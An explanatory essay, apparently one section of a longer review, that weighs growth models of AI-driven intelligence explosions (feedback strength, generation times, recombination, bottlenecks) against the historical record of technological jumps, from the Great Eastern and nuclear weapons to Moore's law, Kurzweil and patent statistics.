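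Chan et al. (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, full automation would move *c* from −1.01 to 0.39. This matches the breakthrough account, since one change in who does the research takes the process well past the threshold. The calculation doesn't show whether full automation would arrive in one step or task by task.

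### Improvements of different sizes

Real improvements arrive irregularly, and some are much bigger than others. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced the smooth curve with a series of jumps. In their model, each improvement arrives after a random wait and multiplies *A* by some factor greater than one. If *c* is positive, the average wait gets shorter as *A* rises. They proved that a runaway is certain when *c* is positive and impossible otherwise, whatever the mix of improvement sizes, as long as the sizes are drawn independently from a single distribution.

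The size of the steps does affect the date. The figures below come from their formulas, with *c* at 0.39 and a starting pace of roughly one doubling every 4.5 months:

| Size of each improvement | Average time to the runaway | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 0.7 months |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 7.0 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 16.4 months |

When each improvement is a doubling, the middle 90% of outcomes runs from about 10 to about 32 months. Li and colleagues say these numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts of AI development, though the pattern is still informative. Short and long waits cancel out across thousands of small improvements, but when progress depends on a few large ones, one long wait can delay everything.

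Acceleration can also be detected earlier when progress comes in small steps. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement, knows the starting pace, and has to decide whether progress is steady or accelerating at a known rate. If each improvement is 1%, the observer needs roughly 130 of them to keep the risk of either mistake down to 5%, and about 60% of the expected time is still left. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs at least six, and no more than a fifth of the time is left. Real observers would do worse in both cases because they see product launches and papers instead of a clean list of improvements.

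### How long each round takes

The equation at the start implicitly assumes that a better technology immediately helps to improve itself. But someone has to train the new model or build the new factory first. Ord calls the time each round of this feedback loop takes the "generation time", and shows that it largely determines whether a mathematical singularity is possible.

Number the rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each round takes some amount of time and adds some amount to *A*. Ord's singularity theorem states that *A* reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

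1. The durations of all the rounds, added together without end, come to a finite total.
2. The gains from all the rounds, added together without end, exceed every finite total.

If the durations add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and finitely many finite gains have a finite total. If the gains have a finite total, *A* can't rise by more than that total, however many rounds take place. If the durations have a finite total but the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and *A* passes every finite level before then.

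Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord gives an example in which the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, while *A* is multiplied by 2<sup>*A*</sup> every time. Growth is extremely fast, but there is no singularity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total. If the *n*th round instead lasts 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup>, the total is finite, and adding just 1/*n* to *A* each round is enough for a singularity, even though the gains shrink toward zero.

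In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case that does reach a singularity. In his example, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they then run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The doubling times keep halving and add up to four years, so computer speed would grow without limit within that time.

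Growth can also accelerate in many ways without ever reaching a singularity. Ord describes a population of AI researchers in which each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total number, because each benefits a little from the others' work. The growth rate rises forever, but the population is finite on every date. Similarly, a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would stay finite on every date if the pattern continued, even though it looks like a runaway.

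A fixed delay rules out a singularity, in the sense of a vertical asymptote, but this seems little reassurance because growth can still be extremely fast. Li and colleagues used the estimates of λ and β above to model a case in which every improvement takes three months to reach the AI workforce. The logarithm of *A* eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If *A* had reached a thousand by then, it would be around a million half a year later and around a trillion half a year after that.

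The theorem implies that a singularity requires rounds of improvement to get shorter, and that large gains are neither necessary nor sufficient. If one advance were decisive in this setting, it would most likely be one that let machines complete in days a round that used to take months, even if the first few rounds achieved very little.

Ord doubts that the rounds of improvement can become arbitrarily short. A successor to the process that prints today's most advanced chips could take decades to develop, while better training methods take months and new scaffolding (the software around a model that organizes its work) can take seconds. The quick rounds improve only a small part of the whole system and would probably stop producing gains unless the slow ones advanced too. He thinks progress could plausibly start with growth at the pace of human research, then have a rising growth rate as AI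 shortens the rounds, then settle into a much faster but steady exponential once they can't get shorter, and finally plateau. Even a tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged would produce a decade's worth of progress each year.

### New ideas from combinations of old ones

The models so far represent the feedback as an exponent. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman tried to explain where that feedback comes from by modeling new ideas as combinations of old ones. He compared research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. Every new variety can be crossed with all the others, and knowledge builds on itself in the same way.

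A society with 300 ideas has 44,850 possible pairs, and one with 600 has 179,700. The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the things one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible", and each invention enlarges it. In a simple version of the model, people try every pair each year and one pair in a thousand is useful. The society with 300 ideas then gains about 45 new ones a year, and the one with 600 gains about 180. Twice as many ideas bring four times as many discoveries, so *c* is 1 and the number of ideas reaches infinity in finite time. Growth is faster still if triples and larger combinations count. The curve looks almost flat for a long time before it rises steeply, which makes this the most dramatic version of the accumulation account.

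The weak point is the assumption that people try all the pairs. Weitzman's main conclusion was that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate new ideas than by our ability to process an abundance of possible ones into usable form. If the laboratories in the example can test 10,000 pairs a year, they find ten useful ideas a year whether they have 45,000 untested pairs or 45 million, so growth in useful ideas is linear even when the number of possible pairs explodes. Testing capacity can change, though. *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) extends Weitzman's framework to include decisions about R&D, so the model also accounts for how much effort goes into research.

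Useful combinations also differ in how useful they are. *Recipes and Economic Growth: A Combinatorial March Down an Exponential Tail* (Jones, 2021) revisits the idea that combinations should matter for growth. The number of combinations can grow much faster than the quality of the best one. For example, if each ingredient is either in or out of a recipe, ten ingredients allow 1,024 recipes, twenty about a million and thirty about a billion. Suppose the quality of recipes follows an exponential distribution, so very good ones are very rare. The best of 1,024 recipes would then be, on average, about 7.5 times as good as the average recipe, the best of a million about 14.4 times and the best of a billion about 21.4 times. Every ten extra ingredients multiply the number of recipes by about a thousand, but raise the quality of the best one by a constant amount, about seven times the average quality.

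The number of possible combinations is therefore a very poor guide to the speed of progress. Almost every field has plenty of untried ideas. Discovery speeds up when researchers can test combinations better or predict which ones are worth testing. AI could help with either, but its help is limited when a test requires waiting for a crop to grow.

### Two fields that help each other

The accumulation account usually involves several fields, and the one-field equation can be extended to two. The numbers here are made up to illustrate the mechanism. Computing and biology both start at level 1 with the same growth rate, *g*. Each has a drag of 0.2, so its growth would slow without the other. Each field also helps the other grow, with strength *m*. The growth rate of computing is then *g* × (computing)<sup>−0.2</sup> × (biology)<sup>*m*</sup>, and the growth rate of biology is the same with the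 fields swapped.

The two fields start at the same level and follow the same rule, so their levels stay equal and one can replace the other in the equation. This gives *c* = *m* − 0.2, where *m* is the mutual help. If *m* is 0.3, *c* is 0.1 and each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, so both fields become infinite in the model after about 15 times the length of the first doubling. If *m* is 0.1, *c* is −0.1 and each doubling takes longer than the last.

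If help flows only from computing to biology, at the full strength of 0.3, computing slows down as it would have alone. Biology speeds up for a while because computing gives it better tools. Its growth rate rises to about 8% above the starting value, then falls too, because computing is slowing down and can't keep speeding biology up forever. Neither field reaches runaway growth, though someone who looked only at biology while it was speeding up might easily have concluded that it would.

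The two fields run away together when the product of the two strengths of help is greater than the product of the two drags, which here is 0.04. Strong help in one direction can compensate for weak help in the other. If computing helped biology with a strength of 0.8, biology would need to help computing with a strength of just over 0.05. But if one field gives the other no help at all, the product is zero, however strong the help in the other direction. Under these assumptions, any argument from convergence depends on how much biology helps computing, and people find it much easier to list examples of computing helping biology.

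One more variation favors the breakthrough account. If computing's feedback on itself is strong enough to overcome its drag, say 0.3 against 0.2, and help flows only from computing to biology, at 0.3, then computing runs away without help and makes biology run away too. Both reach infinity on the same date, so an observer who saw both fields take off at once couldn't tell from that alone whether they had depended on each other.

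Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, built a far more general model, with a network of research sectors that raise one another's productivity. They added a second feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all of software research and only 5% of the research in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. This result doesn't fit neatly with either many small advances or one breakthrough, because one sector changes completely and the rest change slightly. Software is clearly the main cause, but the other sectors contribute.

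### Steps that nobody can speed up

Multiplying feedback strengths together can make growth look too easy, because it lets strength in one place make up for weakness in another, which many processes don't allow. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) draws on an observation by the economist William Baumol, known as cost disease. A string quartet needs the same four players for the same half hour as it did two centuries ago. As factories become more productive, their goods get cheaper, and activities like the quartet take up a growing share of spending. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what we are good at than on what is essential and hard to improve.

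Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and 20 of them go to work that nothing can speed up. If the other 80 days' work becomes ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. If that work becomes a hundred times faster, the project takes 20.8 days, or about 4.8 times as fast. Even if that work took no time at all, the project would still take 20 days, so it can never become more than five times as fast.

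Under such a limit, the value of an advance depends on which part of the work it speeds up, so a breakthrough in machine intelligence could matter less than a routine improvement in laboratory equipment. Once machines do the 80 days' work in less than a day, making them a thousand times cleverer saves less than a day. Better equipment that cuts the slow part from 20 days to ten nearly doubles the overall speed.

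The ceiling holds only while the slow part stays the same size. If people halved it every two years, the ceiling would double every two years, which is ordinary exponential growth. The ceiling would grow faster than exponentially only if each halving came sooner than the last. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough, so the disagreement is about how long some tasks will remain hard to automate.

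The economic record partly supports the pessimists. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that a person with a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Growth in the United States has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. He thinks it is distinctly possible that automating intelligence will raise that rate, but he expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration.

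AI research has its own bottleneck in computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Greater capability alone can't sustain an intelligence explosion, because a fixed stock of chips is then spread over more tasks, with less computing power for each. Greater efficiency acts like growth in the number of automated researchers. So an AI that could do every job in a laboratory would start an explosion only if it also kept finding ways to do those jobs with less computation.

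### Three loops in AI development

Forethought expects AI to take over the software feedback loop first, chip technology next and chip production last. Its paper *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates rest on qualitative reasoning, so they are best read as considered opinion.

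If these estimates are roughly right, the software feedback loop is the fastest but also the most likely to die out. There would be about an even chance that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration, in which case the first AI able to take over software research might be the decisive advance. Otherwise, acceleration would have to wait for the chip feedback loops, which require construction and new equipment. Progress would then look much more like many small advances adding up, even if AI did most of the design.

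Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the case for the software loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, using the number of human researchers as a rough measure of effort. They judged that the software has probably improved faster. If so, replacing the human researchers with AI would make the feedback stronger than the drag, and the first systems able to do all AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months on the same chips.

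The comparison can mislead if something else grew at the same time and contributed to the result. Computing power is the obvious candidate, since laboratories have been buying more of it every year. Chan et al. list limits on computing power and data among the main frictions on the software loop, alongside diminishing returns. How much a shortage of chips would slow the loop depends on whether thought can replace experiments. If more AI researchers can learn the same things from smaller or better-chosen tests, the loop can continue on a fixed stock of chips. But if a new method has to work at full scale before anyone can trust it, the number of full-scale tests sets the pace, and a million additional researchers would mostly be waiting to run them.

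### The numbers that go into the equations

Everything above depends on whether *c* is positive, which the models don't determine. A runaway requires the ratio of λ to β to be above 1. Li and colleagues cite one estimate of this ratio, with a 90% interval from 0.727 to 2.094. An illustrative distribution they chose to fit this interval gives a 74% chance of a runaway. Half of the runaways arrive within about 17 months, but 15% take more than five years and 7% more than ten. The average wait for a runaway is infinite, because ratios just above 1 lead to extremely long delays. Li and colleagues note that their calculation is not evidence for the interval.

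Even the central estimates fit poorly with the theory behind them. In Ord's account of the Jones model, λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's efforts, but the estimate of 1.40 implies that doubling the workforce more than doubles its output. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, *c* would be −0.01, and there would be no runaway. This shows that a modeling choice that looks minor can greatly change the result, but it isn't a corrected estimate, because refitting the data with λ capped at 1 would probably change β as well.

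Ord points out that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from returns measured over a limited period without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, because feedback may strengthen or fade later. He would still count high measured returns as some evidence for an explosion, and he recommends tracking generation times as well.

Whether progress in AI is steady or accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved along a fairly straight line in Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Switching from a measure to its logarithm doesn't change the threshold for a true singularity, because if one grows without limit, so does the other. But the threshold doesn't apply to a measure with a natural maximum, such as the percentage of questions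 a system answers correctly.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists among the remaining tasks estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration and extending its model to separate sectors for software, hardware and data. So it is still largely unknown how strong each feedback loop is and how much the loops strengthen one another, the two quantities most relevant to whether a singularity would come from many advances or one.

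An older model shows the risk of treating such a number as a constant because it fits past data well. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted two thousand years of world population to a curve that reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. The curve described the past quite well, but within about a decade of its publication, the world population growth rate peaked and began to fall, largely because people chose to have fewer children.

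## What past inventions show about jumps and gradual progress

The history of invention can show how often technologies have jumped ahead of their own trends, and sometimes why. It is harder to adjust to fit a conclusion than a growth model, which can produce either runaway growth or a slowdown depending on the numbers chosen. But researchers still have a good deal of freedom in choosing what to measure.

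### The search for jumps

AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop, spent several years looking for sudden jumps in past technological progress, partly to find out how surprising one in AI would be. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to the power of explosives.

The researchers were looking for jumps when they chose these trends. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected about ninety suggestions, some from readers who hoped to win a bounty and some from an image search for steep-looking graphs, then pursued cases for which they could find data. So the share of their trends that jumped is at best a loose upper bound for technology in general.

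One way to measure a jump is to take the time the old trend would have needed to make the same progress and subtract the time it actually took. Suppose a technology stands at 600 units and has been gaining two units a year, and five years later it reaches 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace, so the jump is worth 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses doublings instead. If a technology that has been doubling every ten years improves eightfold in five, it has made three doublings, or 30 years of progress, so the jump is worth 25 years.

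AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is worth at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. A researcher also judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point departs from it, and if so, calls the jump "robust". This judgment is subjective, but without it, a noisy trend with one data point per century would often seem to jump.

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years. There were 88 such jumps altogether, but only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events caused all 14:

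| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
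| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
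| The ceramic YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub>, 1987 | Warmest known superconductor | 140 |

Some of these events mattered very little. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, believed a ship that large was a good idea. Its owners never filled the cargo holds. The Germans built the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians.

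Penicillin isn't on the list. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that American deaths from syphilis fell steeply around the time doctors began using penicillin, but that the fastest fall came slightly earlier. The previous drug seems to have worked about as well in patients who took it, though it was much more unpleasant to take. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which many people credit with transforming the American cotton industry, is missing too. AI Impacts' best guess is that it put the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day only 10 to 25 years ahead of a noisy trend. American cotton production was also growing as fast before the gin as after it.

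An invention can be important without causing a jump, or cause a jump without being important. In the average trend, large robust jumps supplied about 14% of all progress, so most progress came in other ways, even though the sample was chosen for its jumps.

### Jumps made of small steps

Some of the ten jumps came from gradual improvement that didn't show up in the record until later. In 1903, the Wright brothers' first airplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner six years later. A transatlantic flight at that speed would have been only slightly ahead of the trend. But the plane could fly only a few hundred feet, and it took a range of about 1,600 miles to set any transatlantic record. Planes kept getting faster while their range was still too short. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in 1919, they averaged about four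 times the speed of the fastest liner, and sixteen years of improvement appeared in the record at once.

Missiles are an even clearer case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must gain enough speed at the start to reach its target. The shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, while the fastest earlier aircraft in the AI Impacts series flew at 288. The first missile that could cross was therefore bound to break the record by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone who compared the trend in rocket speeds with the trend in airplane speeds could have predicted the jump.

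These two cases support the accumulation account, even though they are listed as discontinuities. Many small gains in engines, fuel and materials led to a sudden change once they passed a threshold. Tracking such gains before they reach the threshold can therefore give advance warning.

Jumps also tend to coincide with lasting changes in pace. By Grace's quick count, 15 of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in 14 of those, at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. In superconductors, for example, the record temperature rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 afterward. For a singularity, the new pace matters more than the jump, because a faster rate of improvement keeps adding gains after the jump is over. Grace warns, though, that nobody has carefully checked the link between jumps and changes in pace.

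### How the measure affects the answer

A jump measured in years of earlier progress looks bigger in a slow field than in a fast one, as Grace's rounded figures for explosives show. Over about a thousand years, chemists raised the power of the best explosive from half that of TNT to twice that, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which is 11 more doublings. At the old pace, these would have taken about 5,600 years, and AI Impacts gets 7,000 from its fuller data.

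The number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, so an equally large one-step improvement in chips, by a factor of more than two thousand, would count as a jump of only about 22 years. To count as a large jump, a new chip would have to be about a quadrillion times better than the last. Several of the smooth trends in the study, such as communication bandwidth, were also growing quickly. They look smooth partly because jumps are measured in years of progress at the previous rate, and the same would be true of AI.

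The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. Compared with the usual linear or exponential curves, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps of more than ten years of expected progress between 1637 and 1876. But their growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, and compared with that curve there were no such jumps. Measured against a hyperbola, the *Great Eastern*'s jump also shrinks, from about 400 years to 11 or 13. It couldn't have been much larger, because that hyperbola reaches infinite ship size by the late 1860s.

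Ships did not become infinitely large after the *Great Eastern*, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for about forty years. Grace welcomes this as an example of what happens when the human world reaches a singularity.

Whether an invention counts as a jump also depends on which quality is measured. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was an enormous advance for short messages, but a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are useful qualities that aren't the main purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all the others.

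AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests one reason is that when people care a lot about some quality, they search hard for ways to improve it, and there are usually plenty of small improvements to find. Christiano's argument that a well-funded industry is unlikely to overlook a cheap, enormous gain relies on the same idea. If this idea is right, AI should progress most smoothly in the abilities that companies are trying hardest to improve, and jumps should be more likely in abilities that nobody is working on.

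### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best historical example for the breakthrough account. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the experiments he was discussing, which fired protons at atoms and used far more energy than they released, though people often cite his remark as a mistake.

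Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, was in London when he read about the speech. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* article dates his response to the next day, although historians dispute the timing. While crossing a street, he realized that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. Chemistry World's *Triggering a nuclear chain reaction* traces the idea to an exchange between disciplines, and chemists already knew about chemical chain reactions.

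Szilard had a mechanism for a nuclear chain reaction but knew of no material that would sustain one. His best candidate, beryllium, had looked promising because physicists had published the wrong mass for helium, but it turned out to be stable. The patent he filed in 1934 relied partly on bound pairs of neutrons that nobody knew how to produce. He later recalled thinking that £2,000 would pay for someone to test the elements one by one, but no physicist he approached was enthusiastic.

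In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. The atomic bomb would have been impossible without fission, but its discovery probably didn't depend on these two scientists. Fermi's group in Rome had split uranium in 1934 without recognizing it, and someone else would very likely have discovered fission soon.

It took another six and a half years to build a weapon. Szilard and Fermi were among those who achieved the first chain reaction in December 1942. The US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* puts the project's peak workforce at 130,000 and its spending by the end of the war at $2.2 billion. About 90% of the money went on building factories and producing the nuclear material, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. The physicists also learned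 that the simplest design, which fires one piece of material into another, would be too long for an aircraft if it used plutonium, so they turned to a much harder design that squeezes the plutonium inward. Officials tested it in New Mexico in July 1945 because they weren't certain it would work, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*

All this engineering still led to a jump. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) suggests two reasons. First, nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy as chemical reactions from the same mass, and there is a wide gap between the strongest chemical fuel and the weakest nuclear one. Second, a chain reaction needs a critical mass, so engineers couldn't start with a weak bomb and improve it. A reader objected that weak bombs are possible, citing the Davy Crockett, a later American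 weapon about as powerful as ten tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so it was still over 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

Most inventions start out much worse than the first atomic bomb did. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a post from the AI Impacts blog, contrasts the bomb with the laser. The laser's advantage in physics over other light sources was at least as large as the bomb's over other explosives, but the first laser was not very useful. Laser builders could make a poor one and then improve it. The Manhattan Project had very little uranium or plutonium and was working during a war, so it solved many practical problems before its first test. The jump in explosive power was therefore sudden partly because of the physics and partly because of these circumstances.

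Explosives also kept improving after the jump to nuclear weapons. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that the best explosive was less than twice as powerful as TNT in 1940, 4,500 times as powerful in 1945 and five million times as powerful by 1960. Counted in doublings, nearly half of that improvement came after the first atomic bomb.

Nuclear weapons may not have brought a sudden drop in the cost of explosive energy. AI Impacts estimates, in 2014 dollars, that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The same explosive energy from an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800, or about $111,000 including a share of the cost of building the factories. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

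A commenter on the AI Impacts post objected to drawing such curves. He thought someone who compared the mass of a uranium atom with the masses of the pieces it splits into would have learned far more about the coming weapon than someone who studied the history of explosives. This is a good objection, because knowing how a thing works is better than extending a trend line, and for fission the calculation takes a few minutes. But nobody has an equivalent calculation for intelligence, so people who study AI look at past trends instead.

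### Moore's law

Computer chips are the best example for the view that a singularity would come from many small advances. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He later changed this to every two years, and the industry has roughly kept to it. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Apple's largest processor of 2022 had 114 billion. That is about 25.6 doublings in 51 years, or about one every two years.

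This progress came from many inventions rather than one. Engineers used shorter wavelengths of light to print finer patterns. They replaced aluminum wiring with copper, stretched the silicon crystal so that current flowed through it more easily, and found insulating layers that leaked less. When flat transistors became too small to switch off properly, they raised part of each one into a fin. Each of these changes solved a different problem that might have slowed progress for years.

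In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) argues that Moore's law predicted the chip industry's development so well partly because it shaped that development. Chip makers adopted the law as their road map and spent vast sums on research to meet it. A company that fell behind schedule had a reason to spend more, and one that got ahead could save its next improvement for the next product, so part of the steady pace was deliberate. Moore's law is therefore good evidence that many small inventions can add up to enormous progress, but weaker evidence that they do so without much coordination.

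The smooth curve also depends on counting transistors rather than measuring clock speed, which sets the pace of a processor's steps. Rising clock speeds helped make processors faster until about 2004. Then heat became a problem, and clock speeds suddenly almost stopped rising, while the number of transistors kept doubling.

Smooth progress can also depend on a decisive advance. Before transistors, computers used vacuum tubes, which nobody could have shrunk to the size of a few dozen atoms. Without the transistor or something like it, progress in computing would have slowed drastically decades ago. But the first transistor, which Bell Labs built in 1947, was unreliable and hard to make, and transistors took more than a decade to replace tubes in computers. Transistors started out about as good as tubes or worse, then improved beyond them, so the switch caused no obvious jump in computing power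 per dollar.

The AI Impacts study shows how often progress is abrupt, but an advance can be decisive without being abrupt. Even if AI improved smoothly, a single discovery could have been essential to that progress.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil extended the pattern of Moore's law to technology as a whole with his "law of accelerating returns", which he set out in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and a 2001 essay. He argued that technology evolves at an accelerating rate because people use the products of each stage to create the next, and that when one method approaches its limits, another takes over. His best-known chart plots how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy since 1900. It covers five kinds of machine: mechanical calculators with electric motors, then machines built with relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The curve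 bends upward even on a logarithmic scale.

He concluded from such trends that the 21st century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the century contains 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460, years of progress.

The essay also contains a small growth model. Let *V* be the power of computers and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build them. Kurzweil assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

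*V* = *aW* and d*W*/d*t* = *bV*

Combining the two gives d*W*/d*t* = *abW*, which is ordinary exponential growth. To get the upward bend in his chart, he added exponentially growing spending on computing to the model. The growth rate of knowledge then rises exponentially too, so knowledge grows as an exponential of an exponential.

Even this faster curve has a finite value on every date, so Kurzweil's model never reaches a singularity in the mathematical sense. The model also leaves out diminishing returns by assuming that each unit of computing power always adds the same amount of knowledge. Because this assumption removes most of the drag on progress, the model can't show that feedback is stronger than that drag.

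His case for a much longer acceleration relies on a chart of milestones, from the origin of life through language and printing to the computer. The chart plots the time between each milestone and the next against how long ago the milestone happened, with both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, and the time between milestones shrinks toward the present.

Almost any list of memorable events would show the same acceleration. Suppose a list has one milestone from a billion years ago, one from 100 million, one from ten million, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, so the points make a straight line on a logarithmic plot. A historian who made such a list in 1800 would have got the same line, ending in 1800. To avoid picking the events himself, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from other sources, including encyclopedias and museums.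 That addresses his own preferences, but the people who made those lists also knew the recent past in much more detail than the distant past.

Nordmann doubted that technology had accelerated. His grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, airplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer, while child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had mainly seen the information age and reproductive technologies such as the birth-control pill. In his view, little had come of the Moon landings, and biotechnology and nanotechnology hadn't yet affected his life.

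Nordmann's argument is a useful correction to Kurzweil, but it has the same weakness, since Nordmann also chose his own milestones. A reader who had at first agreed with him replied with a list of changes since about 1957 that included satellite navigation, medical scanners and the internet. Nordmann's remark that deaths from stroke continued "practically unabated" was also wrong for the United States, where the age-adjusted death rate from stroke had fallen by about three quarters since 1950.

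Nordmann's better argument is against applying one field's growth rate to another. In 2002, people could send two bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface. By 2006 the rate was 40, and enthusiasts predicted that such interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann answered that users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, and that going further would require much more knowledge of how thoughts correspond to events in the brain. He was right that interfaces would not match speech by 2020. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett and colleagues, 2023) reported 62 words a minute for a woman who could no longer speak clearly, about 40% of the speed of ordinary conversation. The researchers recorded the brain signals for the movements of speech and decoded them with machine learning, so an advance in computing did help biology, though not on the schedule of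 Moore's law.

### What counts of inventions show

Statistical studies avoid relying on a few famous cases. In *Invention as a combinatorial process* (2015), Youn, Strumsky and colleagues used US patents from 1790 to 2010 to test the idea behind Weitzman's growth model, that inventors mostly recombine what already exists. The patent office gives each patent one or more codes for the technologies it uses. A patent counts as a new combination if it has two codes that no earlier patent combined, and it introduces a new building block if it has a code that no earlier patent had.

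About 77% of the patents had at least two codes. The share with only one fell from nearly half in the 19th century to about 12% by the end of the period. Roughly 60% of new patents introduced a new combination of codes and 40% reused an old one, and this split hardly changed in two centuries. New codes, however, became so rare that inventors were producing more and more combinations from a set that had almost stopped growing.

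This may be weaker support for the accumulation account than it looks, because patent examiners assign the codes and may find it easier to file a new invention under existing codes once there are many of them. A combination of existing things can also be a large advance. The first nuclear reactor, in 1942, combined uranium, graphite and cadmium, all of which were already known.

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) tried to measure how much each paper or patent changed its field. They mainly used 25 million scientific papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010. They assumed that researchers who cite a disruptive paper stop citing the older work it was based on. Each later paper scores 1 if it cites only the new paper, −1 if it cites both the new paper and its sources, and 0 if it cites only the sources.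 The new paper's disruption score is the average of these scores five years after publication. If six later papers cite only the new one, two cite both and two cite only the sources, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

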